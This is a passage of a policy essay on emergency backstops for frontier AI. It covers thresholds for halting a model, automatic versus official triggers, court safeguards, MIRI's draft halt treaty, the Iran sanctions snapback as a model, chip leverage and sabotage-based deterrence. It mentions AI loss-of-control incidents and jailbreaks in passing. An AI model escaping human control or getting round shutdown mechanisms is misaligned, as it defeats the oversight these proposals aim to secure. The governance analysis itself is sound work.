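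Even a well-drafted trigger depends on someone recognising what has happened. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood its significance only after an audit in July. IFP notes that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. A duty to investigate and report early warning signs would help more than a more detailed severity scale. Governments are no better prepared to respond. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when losing control of a model should start an emergency response.

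### False alarms and misses

Suppose a halt does 2 units of harm in total and would prevent half of a possible 100-unit harm. If the chance of that harm is p, the halt prevents 50p units on average, so it is worthwhile when p is above 4%. At exactly 4%, 24 out of 25 halts would be false alarms, so counting false alarms is a poor way to judge a backstop.

| Situation | Cost of halting | Harm prevented | Halt if the chance exceeds |
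|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Permanent harm, worth 1,000 | 2 | 500 | 0.4% |
| Rivals carry on | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| All developers halt | 8 | 50 | 16% |
| Each false alarm costs another 3 | 2, plus 3 if false | 50 | 9.4% |

If society can't repair the harm, the loss continues and may far exceed 100. If the loss is 1,000, a halt makes sense at a 1 in 250 chance of harm. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) object to treating only the risks as enormous, since powerful AI might also prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. This is a good argument against a permanent ban but a weaker one against a short halt, which only delays the benefits, although the delay still harms people who would have been saved in the meantime.

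When rivals continue with similar models, halting one developer might prevent only a tenth of the harm, and could even make things worse by giving a careless rival the lead. Halting everyone has greater downsides, but in this example it is justified at a lower level of risk than halting one developer.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that false alarms also erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while misses let harm build up unseen. If each false alarm does another 3 in damage to future enforcement, 50p must exceed 2 + 3(1 − p), which raises the threshold to about 9.4%.

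Even when a test sounds accurate, a flagged model's chance of being dangerous can fall between these thresholds. If 1 model in 100 is dangerous, and a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, it would flag 9 dangerous models and 99 safe ones out of 1,000. A flagged model would then have an 8.3% chance of being dangerous, which is high enough to justify a halt in the basic case but not when false alarms damage trust. If a second test is equally accurate and its errors are unrelated to the first's, a model flagged by both has a 45% chance of being dangerous. A short pause for the second test is therefore often better than ignoring the first result or starting a long halt.

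### Automatic action or official discretion?

Stock exchanges stop trading when prices fall past a level fixed in advance, so nobody has to make that decision in a panic. Automatic action is also fast if someone is already measuring the trigger. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the stock exchange example to argue for writing rules while people are calm, but they acknowledge that rules "relocate" discretion to whoever defines, measures and verifies the trigger. If a capability test could halt a model automatically, the people running the test would have much of the power over whether it was halted.

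Officials can act on evidence that nobody foresaw, as they did with the jailbreak in June, but they can also wait too long. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. An automatic trigger can also be late, as the American bank capital thresholds were.

An official's discretion is easier to abuse against one company than an automatic rule is, because the official can find a reason to halt a critic's model and overlook the same fault in an ally's. A rival might still set off an automatic rule by publishing a jailbreak just before a launch. It is probably best to make small consequences automatic and leave large ones to an official. A failed test or a listed incident could bring an immediate report, an inspection and a pause of a few days, and an official would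 have to justify a longer pause.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest another rule that could work automatically. Developers would publish how long each model took to build and how long outsiders took to check it, and say in advance which reviews must finish before the next step. A pause would then depend on unfinished reviews instead of a guess about danger. A developer could game this by defining the reviews narrowly, so an outside body should define them.

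### Safeguards against abuse

The standard of proof is the hardest safeguard to get right. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. If officials had to prove by that standard that a catastrophe was coming, they couldn't act until the chance passed 50%, even though acting is justified at 4% under the basic calculation. A law should instead require good evidence that the risk is above a stated level. Requiring an "imminent" danger, as some proposals do, could rule out action over a stolen model that the thief might not use for a year.

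A court should review the order within days, and the developer should obey it in the meantime. Rosenbacke and colleagues would allow a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend, with a fast right of appeal. Under ARI's proposal, a court would decide whether to extend the 72-hour order.

If a halt has an expiry date, officials have to reconsider its cost before extending it. Suppose a halt costs 2 units a month and would prevent 50 units of harm if the danger is real. A one-month halt is worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 4%. A year-long halt costs 24 units, so if it prevents no more harm than the shorter one, that chance must exceed 48%. Each extension should therefore require stronger evidence than the last, or a good reason to think that more time will reduce the danger.

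Officials should also publish their reasons. They may have to withhold details that would help an attacker, but Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that even when a record's contents are secret, its existence should be public. An order should name the repair or test result that would end it.

These safeguards make halting a model harder, so officials also need a reason not to ignore a dangerous one. An official who wrongly stops a launch has to answer to a judge and angry customers, but may face no consequences for wrongly allowing one until people are hurt. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose recording and reviewing decisions not to act as well.

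### Who knows enough to decide?

Developers know the most about their models but have the least incentive to report a danger, a problem that Gomez and colleagues call "detection asymmetry". Regulators and victims may see the harm without knowing which model contributed to it. Some evidence lies outside the companies. According to Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, intelligence agencies and journalists uncovered state influence campaigns that had left no signal in any developer's systems.

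Because embedded evaluators can't stop anything, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a supervisor inside each developer who could halt a short list of actions, such as releasing a model above a stated capability. A shared fund would pay the supervisors, so no company would pay its own. A contract could set this up before Congress acts, but a developer facing an expensive halt could withdraw, so the group also wants a law. Three of the four writers work on tools for reviewing decisions and stand to benefit if more companies need such tools.

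For a legal backstop in the United States, technical staff at CAISI could make the finding, a named official could issue the order, and a court could decide whether to extend it. CAISI is not ready for this. IFP, which earlier proposed 184 staff, recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year. That amount is less than a tenth of what a developer would have to spend in a year to fall under Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition. IFP also wants CAISI to place staff inside the companies and have direct access to a senior official. That access would speed up decisions but also make it easier for politics to influence the testing. Publishing CAISI's technical finding separately from the official's order would make interference easier to spot.

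IFP proposes that CAISI draft thresholds for the automation of AI research before developers reach them. If a developer crossed one, the government would consider moving researchers and chips from that work to safety, resilience and useful applications. This could be less disruptive than stopping work altogether, though someone would still have to check that the developer had moved them.

Mengesha focuses more on what happens after prevention fails. In experiments modelled on climate change, cooperation collapsed when players didn't know where the catastrophic threshold was, even though they preferred to cooperate. Mengesha attributes this to each player's doubts about what the others would do and, as a remedy, proposes a public registry of emergency plans. A government body would write scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would file plans stating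 what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The body could then find gaps, such as two organisations each expecting the other to shut down a server. Companies may resist because vague plans leave them more freedom, so Mengesha suggests they post bonds, which they would forfeit if they didn't act when their own trigger occurred.

Winter and Bullock argue more broadly for preparing early, because recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers takes years. If governments start only when the danger is obvious, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed", and a frightened government may write harsh and incompetent rules. Winter and Bullock would spend almost any amount on preparation while avoiding heavy regulation for now, and would put definitions that may need updating quickly in regulations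 instead of statutes. Germany decided in June 2026 to set up an AI Security Institute, so early preparation has some support beyond the United States.

Winter and Bullock's timetable may be too slow, though. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028, and an agency that takes years to build may not be ready by then. An agency with expertise but no legal power could only warn people about the dangers it found. Giving the agency a narrow emergency power now would fit Winter and Bullock's approach, provided that it had enough borrowed experts to use that power while it recruited its own.

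The government could hold a drill to find out fairly cheaply whether it was ready. Officials would receive a fictional test result late on a Friday, decide whether it met the standard, reach the right person at the developer and ask a judge for an extension. The developer would practise moving customers to an older model. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop a model that nobody has used or tested "is a claim, not a fact". A drill would also show how long the decision takes, which Congress should know before it chooses between a 72-hour limit and one of several weeks.

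## Could backstops work between countries?

If an American developer defied an order to halt a model, the government could take it to court and, in the end, send marshals to its data centres. No court or police force can do that to the United States or China. A country that thinks another has broken an AI agreement has to enforce the default itself or persuade its allies to help, and it bears the cost.

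This brings back the free-riding problem. Suppose three allies would each gain 5 if a violation were stopped, but whichever ally stopped it would lose 10. Together they would gain 15, but none would act alone. Countries keep many agreements anyway, because each wants the others to keep them too. That works badly if a violator could gain a lasting advantage before anyone responds, as it might with very powerful AI, so a backstop between countries has to catch a breach early.

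### Treaties written before a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that binding agreement on frontier AI is close to impossible for now. The United States sees no reason to limit its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and China can't accept outsiders examining confidential model weights and training methods. Wilkinson and colleagues expect an opening only after a crisis, and they want governments to have a treaty ready when it comes.

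Negotiators would settle in advance the main obligations, the wording and the means of checking compliance. The rest would come in modules, so that governments could pick the parts that suited the crisis. The draft would also contain agreed "red lines". Crossing one, for example by using AI to design a biological weapon, would trigger steps such as reporting the threat to other governments. At home, each government would have emergency powers that started automatically under predefined conditions and allowed it to demand data and temporarily restrict AI systems, subject to review by the courts.

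| Case | What existed beforehand | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Nuclear safety conventions that the Cold War had blocked |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 | The Financial Stability Board and stricter capital rules |
| WannaCry cyberattack, 2017 | A new British cybersecurity centre, but no international body with authority | Reforms in Britain and little elsewhere |
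| COVID-19 | A World Health Organization without enforcement powers | Mostly separate national responses |
| Kigali Amendment, 2016 | A draft written years earlier | A faster deal to phase down certain greenhouse gases |

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that crises produce lasting rules when they hurt all the major powers at once, have a clear cause and are handled by existing institutions. The financial crisis met these conditions. In the pandemic, by contrast, governments argued about where the virus came from and competed for vaccines.

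Five cases can't establish much, and the one that best supports drafting early, Kigali, didn't follow a sudden crisis. An AI disaster could also look more like COVID-19 than the 2008 financial crisis. If an American model shut down Chinese hospitals, Beijing might suspect an attack, and a treaty drafted in advance would not settle whether it was one.

A ready-made treaty binds nobody until governments adopt it, so it isn't quite a backstop. It does save drafting time, which the European Commission would have lacked if its code of practice had failed. Governments could go further and ratify a treaty now whose duties would take effect only if a trigger occurred. That would be harder to negotiate but would leave less to argue about in an emergency. Neither version helps if nobody can recover from the first crisis, and Wilkinson and colleagues call their own approach "explicitly second-best".

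### The off switch

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, thinks that superintelligent AI built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. Its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), calls for countries to build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt frontier AI whenever they choose. Using it would start a "halt", a worldwide moratorium that might last decades. The AI Kill Switch Act in Congress is much narrower, since it would let an official stop one company's system.

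Separating the capacity to halt frontier AI development from the decision to do so is politically useful, because someone who thinks a halt would be a mistake today may still want governments to be able to impose one if the evidence changes. But to have that capacity, governments would need to know where the world's AI chips are and what they are used for, and a government could use that knowledge against its critics or commercial rivals.

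The capacity also gets harder to build with time, because each year adds chips that someone would later have to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that it would take two to five years to develop chips that a rival state could reliably monitor from afar. Until then, inspectors would need physical access.

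### A draft agreement to halt

Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, wrote out the full text of a treaty that the United States and China would lead. These are its main limits:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Other training above 10²² operations | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
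| Clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 | Must be in declared, monitored sites within 120 days |
| Research on more capable general AI, more efficient training or better AI chips | Banned or monitored |

The training limit of 10²⁴ operations is a hundredth of the threshold in many American bills, and some models from 2025 had already passed it. The chip limit makes the training limit harder to evade. Sixteen H100s running nonstop at full speed would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Somebody with an undeclared cluster of legal size could therefore run experiments but could hardly train a banned model in secret.

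The research ban is the most controversial part. Scher and colleagues say they dislike it but see no alternative, because better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve what takes about 8 × 10²⁵ today. Inspectors would then have to look for smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually for home computers.

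Each country would use its own intelligence services and a shared technical body to check compliance, and whistleblowers could claim asylum. A government accused of a breach would have five days to explain itself. If the explanation failed, an executive council, at first only the United States and China, could demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. A country could take "protective actions" as a last resort, including sabotage and military strikes on data centres. It would have to state publicly what would make it stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. I doubt a nuclear power would keep that promise after a foreign air strike on its territory.

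The draft handles the veto over large training runs well, because either country's inspectors can withhold approval, so a run can't go ahead if they disagree. It handles the veto over surprise inspections badly. Inspecting a suspected site needs the council's consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection of its own site. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes against it within 12 hours. The equivalent for a council of two would be to let an inspection proceed unless both members objected.

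Even with that repair, the inspectors would see training code and data, which is close to what Wilkinson and colleagues think China can't accept. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will doesn't exist and that the United States would give up its lead. They suggest starting with transparency and building up in stages. The design is also becoming less effective over time because it mostly restricts training. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model can automate AI research, governments will also have to control how people run existing models, which would take much more intrusive monitoring.

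### How the Iran snapback reversed the veto

Countries have already built one automatic backstop that a great power could not block. UN Security Council sanctions need nine votes out of 15 and no veto from any of the five permanent members, which are Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Western governments feared that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto new sanctions.

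Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, explains how the negotiators got round this in Resolution 2231:

1. Any country in the deal could tell the council that it believed another had significantly failed to keep its commitments.
2. The council then had 30 days to pass a resolution *continuing* the relief.
3. If no such resolution passed, the old sanctions returned.

A permanent member could veto continued sanctions relief, so the veto now helped whoever wanted the sanctions back. No court or inspector had to confirm the breach. The deal's dispute procedure came first, so restoring sanctions took at least about 65 days in practice. Galbraith argues that this kind of clause makes an agreement easier to reach, since nobody is locked in, and gives the countries that can trigger it bargaining power for as long as it lasts. But it lets one country end the deal for everybody,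 and Galbraith would usually set a higher bar for triggering it.

France, Germany and Britain triggered the snapback in late August 2025. On September 8 South Korea, which held the council's presidency, introduced the required draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief (Security Council Report, 2025). The draft failed on September 19 (UN News, 2025). A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay and lost by nine votes to four (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). The sanctions returned on September 27, three weeks before the option to restore them would have expired.

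The threat won a partial concession. The Europeans had offered to hold off if Iran met certain conditions, and in early September Iran agreed with the IAEA on terms for resuming inspections. But France complained that Iran still would not say where it kept about 450 kilograms of enriched uranium. By then the default was a much weaker threat, because the United States had left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and in June 2025 it had joined Israel in bombing Iranian nuclear sites. In the compliance condition, D was only what UN sanctions would add to the US sanctions and the bombing, which may not have been much.

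Russia and Iran called the snapback illegal. A year later the sanctions were still formally in force, but the expert panel meant to monitor them had never started work because the council had not approved its members. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that Russia and China then vetoed a renewal of the panel's mandate, although 11 members voted for it. After the vote the American delegation said it would stop trying to set up the panel and work on updating the sanctions list instead, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The negotiators had designed the snapback so that a veto could not stop the sanctions from returning, but a veto could still block the panel that would monitor them.

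An AI agreement could borrow the device. The United States might suspend some of its controls on chip exports to China in return for inspections, with the controls returning automatically if it alleged a breach and the two governments didn't agree to keep them suspended. The Iran case suggests several changes:

- The agreement should name the monitors and fund them from the start, so that nobody can block them later.
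- Shipments should stop on the day of the complaint. Sixty-five days is long enough to import a great many chips, and nobody can recall them afterwards.
- The text should say whether a country that has left can still pull the trigger. The United States tried to do so in 2020, two years after leaving the Iran deal, and most of the council refused to recognise the attempt.
- Allies that make chips or chip equipment should commit to restoring their own controls at the same time.

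The comparison is limited because Iran is much weaker than the countries that imposed the sanctions and could do little to hurt them in return. The United States and China could seriously damage each other's economies, so each would hesitate to trigger a snapback and knows that the other would too.

### Leverage from chips

Chips are the obvious thing to withhold. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. American firms such as Nvidia design many of the chips. Under the MIRI draft, only members could own or make AI chips in large numbers, so a country would gain access to chips by joining and lose it if it cheated.

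This leverage works slowly. A country that loses its supply can keep using the chips it has, so the threat matters most to a country that plans to expand and least to one with a large stockpile. The leverage also weakens with use. In April 2025 the United States stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, then allowed sales again that summer. Chinese authorities responded by discouraging companies from buying the chip, because they preferred worse domestic chips to a supply that the United States could cut off again.

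Suppose a cut-off would do a country 100 units of harm today, and fear of it leads the country to reduce its dependence by a fifth each year. After four years, the same cut-off would do only 41 units of harm. The objection that export controls speed up a rival's supply chain is therefore serious, though it is easy to overstate. China was trying to build its own chip industry long before the controls of 2022, and nobody knows how much sooner it will succeed because of them. Continuing to supply a buyer as long as it complies should also provoke less investment in domestic alternatives than a permanent ban, but only if the buyer trusts the seller not to invent violations.

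Chip controls also invite retaliation. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, which many foreign manufacturers need. Chip controls might also make the Chinese government more willing to risk a conflict over Taiwan, which it claims and where much of the world's chip production is located, if it expected to lose both its chip supply and the AI race. Scher and colleagues hope to include Taiwan in their proposed agreement the way nuclear safeguards do, with Taiwan accepting IAEA inspections without being a party to the main treaty. This would settle Taiwan's legal position, but the risk of a military conflict would remain.

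### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think countries could restrain one another without a treaty. Each would hold back because it expected rivals to sabotage any project that came close to a decisive lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction," by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

Barnett and Scher doubt that mutual threats of sabotage would be stable. Rivals would have to be able to see into each other's projects and damage them, and both are plausible only while frontier training needs many thousands of chips in places that satellites can find. Each developer's security would also have to keep out terrorists while remaining weak enough for foreign spies to get through. Ordinary safety work could upset that balance. If Anthropic used its six-week delay to secure its model weights properly, for example, China would find Anthropic's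 projects harder to watch. Barnett and Scher rate four possible futures, and they give the threat of sabotage a high risk of war and the off switch a low one. They favour the off switch, but the reasoning about visibility doesn't depend on that preference.

False alarms would do far more harm than with a domestic halt. In the earlier example, a halt that could prevent 50 units of harm was worthwhile above a 4% chance of that harm. If sabotage had a 5% chance of starting a war that did 1,000 units of harm, its expected harm would be 50 units, so it would break even only if the harm it could prevent were otherwise certain. For a permanent catastrophe, where acting could prevent 500 units, the threshold would be 10%. A government would have to estimate the chance of harm from a secret foreign project whose training run might look like any other. The other country might also struggle to tell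 whether its run had failed because of a bug or sabotage.

Unlike the MIRI draft, deterrence without a treaty has no agreed trigger and no agreed way out.

### Pause first or talk first?

Amodei has argued that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote in November 2026 that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he thinks companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

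Lifland and the AI Futures Project want nearly the reverse. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious. They would then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown, and the MIRI draft is one of the agreements they have in mind. They would resume research only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as competition with China allowed, while trying to slow China as well.

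The disagreement is mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe. Lifland reads Amodei as believing that careful domestic rules could make the risk very small. The AI Futures Project thinks that getting the risk that low will take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead. It estimates that Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. If the project is right about how long this will take, no purely American policy is enough, and some agreement with China is necessary, however unlikely it looks.

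An open-ended pause before talks would weaken the American bargaining position. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after the United States stopped, so China would do better by dragging out the negotiations. A pause with a fixed end would avoid this. If American developers stopped for 60 days and then resumed unless China had accepted first inspections, China would lose by stalling. Sixty days is too short to agree on a treaty but long enough to find out whether China wants one. Amodei's objection about authoritarian states is strong against a long pause by one side but much weaker against a 60-day pause, particularly since his own company has already put off a training run for six weeks.

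Official talks are nowhere near establishing backstops between countries. The UN has created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but Wilkinson and colleagues point out that it lacks enforcement power and that decisions by consensus tend towards the least that everyone will accept. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

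The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes it a better place to start than a group of allies. The announced plan sets out principles but no consequences for a country that ignores them. Disclosure would be the easiest part to back with a default, because a missed report is simple to verify. For example, if a government failed to report a serious incident within a set time, the compact could require the other members to share what they knew about it and allow them to ask to send experts. This would not threaten any country's chip supply, and it would give the members some practice in enforcing a rule on one another.
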